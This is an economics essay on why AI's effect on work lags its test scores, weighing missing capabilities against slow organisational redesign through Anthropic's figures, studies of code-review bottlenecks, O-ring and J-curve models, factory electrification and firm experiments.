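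Anthropic spent $2.01 on computing for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025, and 55 cents a year later (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, 2026). These costs include developing new models, so they do not show how much Anthropic subsidised each customer's use, but the fall suggests that subsidy explains less of its revenue than it once might have. In the third quarter it spent 59 cents per dollar earned, based on the $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). It also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, which Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes to computing power hired at short notice.

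### Why use lags behind test scores

The middle estimate is that AI does the equivalent of about 7% of the world's knowledge work, yet graders preferred GPT-5.5's documents and spreadsheets to those of experienced professionals in more than half of comparisons. Either the tests don't measure something employers need, or employers are slow to use what the models can do.

Patel takes the former view. In a December 2025 essay, he dismissed the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope", a way to avoid admitting what the models lack. He argued that an AI as able as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's entire files within minutes and its copies could share what they learned. In his view, companies hire people all the time even though they can't tell in advance who will be good, and copying an AI that has proved itself would avoid that risk. He concluded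 that AI firms earn far less than the tens of trillions paid to knowledge workers because their models are far less capable than those workers.

The history of offshoring casts some doubt on this argument. Skilled programmers in India have long been able to work remotely for a fraction of American wages, but American firms took decades to move even part of their programming there. The firms had to learn whom to trust, how to write instructions for people they never met, and which work to keep at home. Patel could answer that an AI can work at any hour and attend every meeting. But some of the delay would remain, because managers would still have to decide what to delegate and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

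Narayanan and Kapoor think the delay would be long however capable the models were. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their forecast that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They argue that electricity and computers took that long because firms had to develop products, train staff and change procedures, and that AI must go through the same steps. They expect caution to slow adoption further in risky fields. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

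That example supports Patel's view as much as theirs. The hospitals would have been right to stop using the tool, because it did not work. Some of what looks like slow diffusion is the time people need to discover that a tool lacks an ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% within three. But they point out that computers were expensive while chatbots are often free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. This is a fair point about user numbers, but it's harder to apply to revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who spend that much are doing more than trying out a free tool.

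*Lab vs. Life* raises two further objections. AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to rearrange jobs around earlier machines. And even if established firms move slowly, a few companies or countries might adopt AI quickly and drive the slower firms out of business.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a position between the two. Talking to Patel in February 2026, he described diffusion as faster than for any earlier technology but still subject to limits. He said individual programmers and start-ups adopted his company's coding agent months before large enterprises did, because an enterprise needs legal and security reviews and its leaders must persuade thousands of people who work less closely with the technology. Amodei sells AI and wants customers to believe that their competitors are adopting it quickly. The revenue figures fit his description, but they also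 fit the explanation that each new model can do a little more of what customers wanted all along.

The economist Robin Hanson combined both explanations in November 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He doubts that skill at mathematics and code makes an AI much quicker to learn other work, so he thinks AI still lacks some abilities. He also expects that even an AI that improved itself rapidly in those fields "would still take decades to greatly penetrate the world economy", as general-purpose technologies have in the past. As evidence, he says customers' payments to AI firms have "plateaued" far below the level that would justify current spending.

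The claim of a plateau does not fit Anthropic's October figure, although it would have been more plausible in September. The comparison with spending is a stronger argument. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing, about eleven times its yearly run rate. That makes the investment risky, but it is weak evidence about the AI's ability, because a company can overspend on a product that works.

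Hanson's readers mostly blamed organisations. One pointed out that even the shrewder senior managers began adapting to coding agents only about six months ago, and that no one involved has yet been through an annual review or a hiring plan for the next year. Another predicted that if someone used AI to make a piece of shared software three times faster, colleagues would reject the change because they would need to understand it and trust the AI that wrote it. But the same reader also complained that AI lacks persistent memory and independent goals, and can't push a change through an organisation on its own. These are limits of the AI, since a human engineer with a good idea and suspicious colleagues would spend a few weeks winning them over.

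The two explanations can therefore both be true. Today's models may lack abilities that employers need, while more capable ones would still face years of delay. Low revenue now is consistent with both explanations, and it can't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about systems that don't exist yet.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Better evidence would come from cases in which one of the two causes is absent or stays constant.

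| Observation | Expected if abilities are missing | Expected if diffusion is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Results where legal and organisational obstacles are lowest | Modest even there | Large there, small elsewhere |
| New firms compared with old ones in the same trade | Little difference | New firms do much better |
| A model improves while price, product and rules stay the same | Use rises within weeks | Use hardly changes |

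If old procedures limit the gains from AI, new firms should benefit first because they have none. The available surveys don't test this properly. The US Chamber of Commerce found that small businesses using AI were at least seven percentage points more likely than non-users to report growth in sales, profit and staff, but a thriving business also has more money and time to experiment. A fair test would follow every firm founded in a given year, including those that failed, and compare their output per employee with that of older competitors. It would also have to account for the customers and data that new firms lack.

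The effect of a better model is easier to isolate, because suppliers often replace the model inside an existing product. Ideally a supplier would give the new model to a random half of its customers without changing the price, but announcements are only a rough substitute for such a trial. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that weekly users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had doubled since 1 January and that the product's run-rate revenue had more than doubled to over $2.5 billion. Few companies can redesign their procedures in six weeks, so a better product or its growing reputation is a more likely cause than reorganisation. The growth may not have come from a better model, since demand for ChatGPT surged at its launch without any new ability.

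In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter largely to the models. He says customers disliked several versions of Claude and were impressed by Astra, though he also mentions claims that the season hurt sales. If he is right, customers who already use AI respond to model quality within months. But a firm that moves from Claude to Astra doesn't increase the number of firms using AI. This therefore helps to explain how much existing users buy, but has little bearing on the three quarters of firms that don't use AI.

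Existing customers are responsible for much of Anthropic's growth. The Indian Express reports that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the group now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left. These firms had completed their legal and security reviews before the increase, which suggests that it came from better models or greater skill at using them rather than from the removal of formal obstacles, at least among companies willing to buy.

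### The laboratories' own research

The companies that build AI models probably face the fewest legal and organisational obstacles to using them. Their researchers can use a new model before it goes on sale, without a contract or a sales pitch, and they understand its weaknesses better than any customer does. They also want it to succeed. If slow adoption were the main reason for AI's small effect on the economy, AI should have a very large effect inside these companies.

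Anthropic uses Claude heavily. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint. In the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the share depends on how much credit those models give Claude.

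Yet Anthropic has also said that it finds no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI, so a 45-fold increase in code has produced less than a twofold increase in progress. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress because an agent may write 10,000 lines where a careful engineer would have written 500, and many of the lines may belong to experiments that lead nowhere. The company's revenue per employee, which rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, is no better a measure because it mostly reflects demand for Claude.

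Anthropic could truthfully report "no doubling" even if AI had made research 50% faster, a gain most industries would consider extraordinary. Progress is also hard to measure, and it is harder to attribute to AI because the company has added staff and computing power at the same time.

The finding does count against the idea that legal and managerial barriers are all that holds back capable AI. Anthropic has already let AI do the work, and the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows how quickly AI's role can grow when a company allows it. Something else must be holding back progress there. It could be poor judgement, since agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering but still wrote papers that the reviewers rejected. It could also be limited computing power, because an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a week takes a week no matter who designed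 it. Anthropic could test these explanations by giving some teams more computing power and others a better model, then comparing how much each group speeds up.

The finding may already be out of date. Hanson mentions a recent METR report that Anthropic's rate of improvement on key measures had roughly doubled. He suggests several explanations other than AI doing the research, including a one-time jump, benchmarks close to saturation and a shift of computing power towards a different kind of training. If the faster rate lasts, it would be useful to check whether laboratories with similar computing power but less help from AI have also sped up.

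Anthropic also has a financial reason to present Claude as a researcher. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors should therefore be more cautious about the 26% figure than about the admission that progress has not doubled, because the admission does less to sell the shares.

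Research at a leading laboratory is an unusual job, however. Much of it is code that a computer can check, which suits current models, but it also requires new ideas. A system could fail to double the speed of such research and still do most of the work in an insurance office. The laboratories' experience is good evidence that AI can't yet replace their best researchers, but much weaker evidence about whether it can replace claims handlers, whose employers have adopted AI more slowly and whose work seldom depends on original ideas.

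## Why work must be reorganised before a new ability pays

Anthropic's code output has grown far faster than its research progress. That gap is unusually wide, but smaller gaps appear wherever work passes through several stages. Speeding up one stage with AI can save no more than the time that stage used to take. Larger gains usually require organisational redesign: changing who does what, in which order and under whose authority, so that people can use the new technology well.

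### How a faster task moves the queue

Suppose a software release takes 100 days. Coding takes 40 of them, review by other programmers takes 30, and everything else, such as deciding what to build, takes 30. AI then makes coding five times faster.

| Situation | Coding | Review | Other work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 days | 30 days | 30 days | 100 days | 1.00 |
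| Coding five times faster | 8 days | 30 days | 30 days | 68 days | 1.47 |
| Review also halved | 8 days | 15 days | 30 days | 53 days | 1.89 |
| Instant coding, review unchanged | 0 days | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 1.67 |

In general, if a task takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − p + p/s). Even instant coding would help less than making coding five times faster and review quicker. Halving review time saves 15 days with or without AI, but it would speed up the old process by a factor of 1.18 and the process with faster coding by a factor of 1.28. The firm therefore has more reason to improve review after it adopts AI than before.

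A team usually works on many changes at once, so its slowest stage, the bottleneck task, limits total output however fast the other tasks become. For example, a team might have six people who write code and four who review it. If each coder finishes two changes a week and each reviewer checks three, the team completes 12. If AI then lets each coder finish ten, the coders produce 60 changes a week, but the reviewers still check only 12. Output doesn't rise, and another 48 changes join the review queue every week.

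If four of the coders switch to reviewing, the other two write 20 changes a week and the eight reviewers have time for all of them. Output rises by two thirds, although the AI is no more capable than before. Changing who has authority could add more. With three coders and seven reviewers, the team could complete 30 changes a week if its manager let nine simple ones through without human review. Changing the order of work might also help, because reviewers who approve a plan before anyone writes the code should reject fewer finished changes. Reorganising has drawbacks too, since a good coder may be a poor reviewer or may hate the job.

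### What happened to software output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that tried to double its output with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so conditions were unusually favourable.

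The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that the effect grows with use and that these methods miss much of it.

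The engineers do not seem to have met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer began to use AI, and took roughly nine months of use to double. The developers may have been learning to use the tools during that time, or the tools may have improved, since Anthropic released three stronger models during the period. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the delay is not clear evidence that people needed time to adapt.

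Meanwhile, work began to pile up at code review. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded mainly by changing the process. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of them, 21% instead of 39%. Part of the gain from AI coding therefore depended on a decision to accept more code with little human attention.

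Pull requests are also only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

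| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The closer a measure is to something a customer can use, the smaller the gain. A company that sets its target in pull requests could therefore double them and release far less than twice as much software. Counting releases may understate the gain, though, because one release may now contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the additional apps were poor or people needed time to discover the good ones, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, which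 doesn't need to find customers.

Demirer and colleagues estimate from the shrinking gains that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate is close to zero, the value at which the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a severe shortage of the other.

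A small formula shows how severe the limit is. If A is what AI supplies, H is human effort and both have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. With A and H both at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, but even unlimited A raises it by only 26%. Doubling AI's contribution therefore brings most of the benefit that AI can bring without a change in human work.

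### Checking as the new limit

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning from software to the whole economy. They argue that human verification, rather than intelligence, now limits growth. Verification here means checking that work is right, auditing it and taking responsibility for it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human attention. The "Measurability Gap" is their term for the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

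Consider a lawyer who spends four hours drafting a contract and one hour checking it. If AI drafts contracts instantly, she can complete five in the five hours that one used to take. No further improvement in drafting would let her complete a sixth in that time. If her time costs $200 an hour, a checked contract costs at least $200, even if the draft costs only a few cents.

She could stop checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will deploy work nobody has verified, and that the economy will fill with output that looks useful but isn't. The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway in this direction by handing much of its review to AI, and the share of changes its developers later had to reverse did not rise. AI may be able to do much of the checking, which would make human attention a weaker limit than Catalini and colleagues suppose. But the faults may not have surfaced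 yet, since a count of reversals misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

The limit is looser for work with automatic checks, such as programming, than for a contract, where a lawyer may have to judge whether the client is protected. Liability is a separate reason for human checking, because somebody has to answer for mistakes even if they are rare. Catalini thinks the capacity for checking can change. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, he recommends investing in tools that monitor AI output and bring people back in when necessary.

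A queue for review could result from an old process or from a deficiency in the AI, and an assessor should try to separate the two. At one company, people already reviewed 89% of pull requests before its AI drive, so the need for some review is not evidence of a deficiency in the AI. Any extra scrutiny that the AI's work requires is more informative. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same developer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that most reported more pull requests and changed expectations of how authors should communicate. Reviewers also complained of low-effort AI submissions from newcomers, a problem that reflects on the people submitting the code as much as on the models.

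### O-ring production

The economist Michael Kremer published a theory of such weak links, the O-ring model, in 1993. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives an everyday example: nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe.

In the simplified version in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), a firm's output is the product of what its workers achieve:

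Z = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Yₙ

Suppose three workers perform their tasks at 90%, 90% and 50% of the ideal standard, and output is the product of the three. Output is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41% of the maximum. Perfecting the first worker's task raises it to 45%, whereas perfecting the third worker's raises it to 81%. If the first two workers were also at 50%, perfecting the third task would raise output only from 12.5% to 25%. An AI that perfects one task is therefore worth more to a firm whose other tasks already go well, and a badly run firm may see little benefit from an excellent model.

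Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker's time is limited, so if a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others more carefully. They call this the focus mechanism. For example, a worker might spend two hours a day on each of three essential tasks. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities, her daily output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If AI then does one task as well as she did, she can spend three hours on each of the others. Output more than doubles, to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, although AI took over only a third of her hours. The assumption about quality is generous, since doubling the preparation for a negotiation, for instance, rarely makes it twice as successful.

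Now suppose the AI's quality on its task is only 0.8. Output would be 0.8 × 3 × 3 = 7.2, below the original 8, so the firm would be right not to use it. At a quality of 0.9, output would be 8.1, just enough to make adoption worthwhile. A model can therefore improve steadily for years without being used for a task, until a small improvement leads many firms to adopt it. Before that point, an observer might blame slow organisational change for the lack of adoption when the model is not yet good enough.

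Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result for consecutive steps. It can arise simply because checking the work costs money each time AI hands it back to a person. Suppose a person does each of three steps for $10. AI does the first and third for $2 each but the second for $12, and each uninterrupted run of AI steps needs a $6 check. If AI does only the first and third steps, the total is $26, including two checks. If it does all three, only one check is needed and the total is $22, so the firm saves money by giving AI a step that a person does more cheaply.

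A manager who considers one task at a time would leave the second step with its present owner, save $4 on the original $30, and conclude that AI was a modest improvement. She would never discover that rebuilding the process around a single check would save $8 with the same model, bringing the cost down to $22.

Once AI takes over part of a job, somebody has to decide what to do with the rest. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital could combine advising doctors and supervising the AI in one role, or it could have a specialist supervise the AI while a senior doctor concentrates on advice. The two arrangements need different people and training, so the gain from the AI may depend on which one the hospital chooses.

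### How factories adopted electricity

The electric motor is the best-known example of a technology whose benefits came only after work was reorganised. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used the motor's history to explain why computers had by then done little to raise measured productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that all the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and that a broken shaft could stop production in an entire room. Owners built factories with many floors around the engine, according to History News Network's summary of David's argument.

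Manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883. Most put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms. The mill benefited because it could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor went on as before.

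From the mid-1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Later they gave every machine its own motor, which allowed them to rearrange almost everything else. Without heavy shafts to support, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order they were used.

The gains from electricity took decades to appear. Power stations were operating in New York and London by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Steam then supplied about 80% of the power driving American factory machinery, and it was 1929 before electric motors supplied about 78%. Manufacturing output per hour of labour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% over the next ten years, according to the index Devine reproduces. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and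 1919, then rose by 52% over the next ten years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to the new kind of electric factory, which saved both capital and labour.

David's explanation for the delay, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, is that factory owners already had serviceable plants designed for water and steam, and it didn't pay to replace them. Waiting could be sensible, because an owner with a sound building and a working engine would have lost money by tearing them down to get a better layout.

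But part of the delay came from the technology. Before 1885 the available motors usually had less than one horsepower, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. Someone who judged electricity in 1890 by its effect on factories would have seen the results of weak motors and expensive current as well as of conservative owners. The war and other changes in industry also make it hard to say how much of the later surge came from the new layout.

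The comparison with AI helps explain why work must be reorganised, but it is an unreliable guide to how long that takes. A factory building lasts decades, whereas a manager can change a review procedure in a week. The software company reached its target in ten months, but its older code resembles the old factories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

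### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it earns any. A technology yields little without complementary investment, which is spending on training, data, software and new procedures. Most of this spending never appears in a firm's accounts as an asset. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this omission can make a successful technology look like a failure at first and better than it is later.

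Suppose a firm of 100 people moves 10 of them from ordinary work to redesigning the firm around AI. If output is proportional to the number of people doing ordinary work, it falls by 10%. A year later the redesign is finished, everyone returns to ordinary work, and the firm produces 20% more than at the start.

| Period | People producing | People redesigning | Measured output | Change from previous period |
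|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| During the redesign | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 120 | +33% |

The payroll is the same throughout, so measured output per employee falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. Both figures are misleading. During the redesign, 10 people were developing a better way of working, which the accounts did not count as output. If that work was worth as much as the output given up for it, the firm's true output never fell. The later rise from 90 to 120 overstates the improvement, because output was originally 100. The firm gave up 10 units of output during the redesign and then gained 20 a year, so it recovered the loss in six months.

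For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in measured productivity growth with a formula. For one type of investment it is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the full value of an investment, including the training and reorganisation that go with it, divided by its purchase price. The term zI/Y is visible spending on the investment as a share of output. The last term is the growth rate of this spending minus the growth rate of the capital stock.

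Suppose every dollar spent on AI software comes with two dollars of unrecorded spending on reorganisation, and the recorded spending is 2% of output. If recorded spending grows by 30% a year and the stock of AI software by 5%, the statistics understate annual productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.05), or one percentage point. If recorded spending later levels off while the stock still grows by 10% a year, the statistics overstate growth by 0.4 points. The error disappears once recorded spending and the stock grow at the same rate, even if firms continue to spend heavily on reorganisation.

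The quantity λ/z is hard to measure because nobody records the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock-market prices. In their data, a dollar of research and development capital goes with about two to three dollars of market value, and they attribute the excess to unrecorded assets and adjustment costs. In the version published in 2021, they calculated that correcting for investments related to computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The method relies on investors valuing companies correctly, so if enthusiasm has pushed share prices too high, it overstates hidden investment.

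Firms can also use the J-curve to excuse a bad investment. A firm whose output falls by 10% after it buys AI might be partway through a successful redesign, or it might have wasted its money, and the first year's accounts would look the same. An assessor should ask the firm how many people work on the redesign, what they have changed so far and when it expects output to recover. The J-curve can't explain the fall if nobody has left ordinary work to redesign anything.

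### Whether a more capable AI would avoid the delay

All of this assumes that people do some of the stages. An AI that could do every task in a job would leave no human bottleneck inside that job. Suppose AI makes 90% of a process a hundred times faster and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. The whole process becomes about 9 times faster. If AI then does the last 10% a hundred times faster too, the whole process becomes 100 times faster. *Workflows and Automation* finds a similar pattern for a different reason. People often keep doing a few automatable tasks because the practice makes them better at the rest of the job, so automating the first few tasks in a cluster adds little compared with automating the rest. The modest increase in software releases is therefore weak evidence about what a more complete AI would achieve.

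Each job is only part of a larger process. Software developers who work a hundred times faster still need somebody to decide what is worth building, and customers who notice it. App stores already have more new apps than people seem to want. If AI takes over the neighbouring jobs as well, work will wait for whoever remains, who may be a regulator, a supplier or a buyer.

A capable AI might also plan the reorganisation. It could find where work is held up, write the software that connects two departments, draft new procedures and train the staff. This would shorten the delay, perhaps greatly, since firms have had to work this out by trial and error. But managers would still have to approve the plan, and they would want evidence that it worked. Some of that evidence arrives at a fixed pace. An accounts department, for example, closes its books once a month, however quickly the AI does it. Employees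 may also have reasons not to tell a system that might replace them how they really do their work.

The objection therefore defeats any forecast that AI must take forty years because electricity did, though it doesn't show that there would be no delay. It also creates a problem for anyone who defends a claim that AGI has arrived by citing the need for reorganisation. Companies don't normally have to redesign a department to benefit from hiring one more competent person. If an AI has such a person's abilities, it should be able to pass a hiring trial for an existing job, working at an ordinary pace. The firm may have to change its review process before the AI's extra speed is useful, but the AI's ability to do the job should be apparent before then.

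## What happened in firms that redesigned roles and processes

Researchers can test whether weak models or poor organisation is holding firms back by giving two groups of firms the same models and helping only one group to reorganise. The models' ability then can't explain any difference between the groups.

### Experiments on firms and teams

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* A randomly chosen group also studied companies that had reorganised their workflows, teams and business models around AI. The others attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

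The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for staff was no different. One of them built a chain of AI steps for classification, compliance checks and pricing bids. That startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme without hiring any technical staff.

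The revenue figure may overstate what a typical startup gained, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Suppose nine startups earn $1,000 each and one earns $11,000. If only the largest grows, to $29,000, the group's revenue rises from $20,000 to $38,000, which is 1.9 times as much, although the other nine have gained nothing. The 12% increase in tasks is probably a better guide to the typical gain.

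The trial randomly assigned which startups received information about reorganising, not which ones reorganised, so some may have changed very little. Young companies also have few old procedures to dismantle. Because the trial gave every startup the tools and the training, it can't establish the Harvard institute's conclusion that neither the cost of the technology nor a lack of skill is the ultimate obstacle to gains from AI. A firm without the tools or training might gain more from them than from case studies.

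*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment that varied the make-up of teams at Procter & Gamble, a large, established consumer-goods manufacturer. In mid-2024, 791 of the company's professionals spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. They worked either alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

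| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a score in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.25 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

The table gives quality in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average proposal from one person with AI beats about 65% of proposals from people working alone without AI. The figure is 60% for pairs without AI and about 65% for pairs with AI. Working with a colleague therefore improved proposals when nobody had AI, but made almost no difference when both people had it. The improvement from giving AI to pairs was small enough that it could be due to chance.

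Pairs with AI were the most likely to write an outstanding proposal, but two people who work separately with AI have about the same chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.923², or 15%, if their results are independent). A manager might therefore conclude that the company should split the pairs and get two proposals instead of one.

Someone would then have to recognise the best proposal. In the experiment, each participant or pair began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Those with AI picked their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. By splitting pairs into individuals, the company could therefore get more proposals but find it harder to choose between them. The experiment measured only proposals, not products or sales. AI added about 500 words to proposals that otherwise averaged 381, and the extra length may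 have impressed the judges.

Firms can get some gains from AI without reorganising. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised trials at an online retailer that added AI to separate workflows. A pre-sale chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, while AI in the advertising workflows had no detectable effect. If AI can take over a self-contained task such as answering shoppers' questions, the lack of a wider redesign is a weak explanation for seeing no benefit.

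### Early losses and later growth in manufacturing

Experiments last days or weeks, so evidence about longer periods has to come from company records. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, combined US Census Bureau surveys with data on tens of thousands of manufacturers. By 2021, before ChatGPT was released, about 23% of plants used some form of industrial AI, such as machine vision or systems that predict equipment failures.

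Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A plant one standard deviation above the average on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and other inputs. When McElheran and colleagues followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a loss of about 2%.

A third method gave an estimated productivity loss of 44%. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The second group used more AI and was less productive, and the method attributes the lower productivity to that use. This is valid only if AI expertise has no other connection with productivity. Even then, the estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample. All three methods point to a loss, but their estimates differ too much to show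 how large it was for an ordinary plant.

Some of the loss came from the way plants reorganised. AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old also gave up management practices that had worked for them. Fewer had frontline workers review performance figures, and fewer made sure everyone knew the production targets. Workers on the line may have relied on these routines to report problems.

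McElheran and colleagues calculate that the lost practices explain roughly half of the fall in productivity at old plants, because they account for a 32% loss out of a total of 68%. But percentage losses multiply. Losing the practices would leave about two thirds of the original productivity, and other causes would have to halve that to produce the 68% loss. Measured this way, the practices explain only about a third of the fall. The 32% and 68% figures also depend on the method that gave the doubtful 44%.

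Later results were better. Among younger plants, those with more AI had about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Firms with more AI also increased their workforce by 0.8% over four years in which manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only businesses that survived, so if AI drove some weak firms out of business, they overstate how well a firm considering AI could expect to do. The records also don't show when the later gains outweighed the earlier losses.

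The losses are consistent with the early dip in a productivity J-curve, though here they reflect real disruption as well as investment that the accounts leave out. They also show that redesign can harm a firm. Managers who reorganise around AI may discard something the firm needs and not notice until output falls.

### What executives report

Surveys cover newer AI and more industries, but they record what managers believe. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, where 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten executives said they had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity in their firm over the previous three years. At most about one in seven firms using AI had therefore seen an effect.

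The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the survey was run by two central banks, a regional branch of the US Federal Reserve and an Australian university, none of which sells AI. The answers describe firms in general, so they provide a baseline against which to compare firms that have redesigned their work.

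Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment, but they did find a shift from routine clerical work to skilled technical work.

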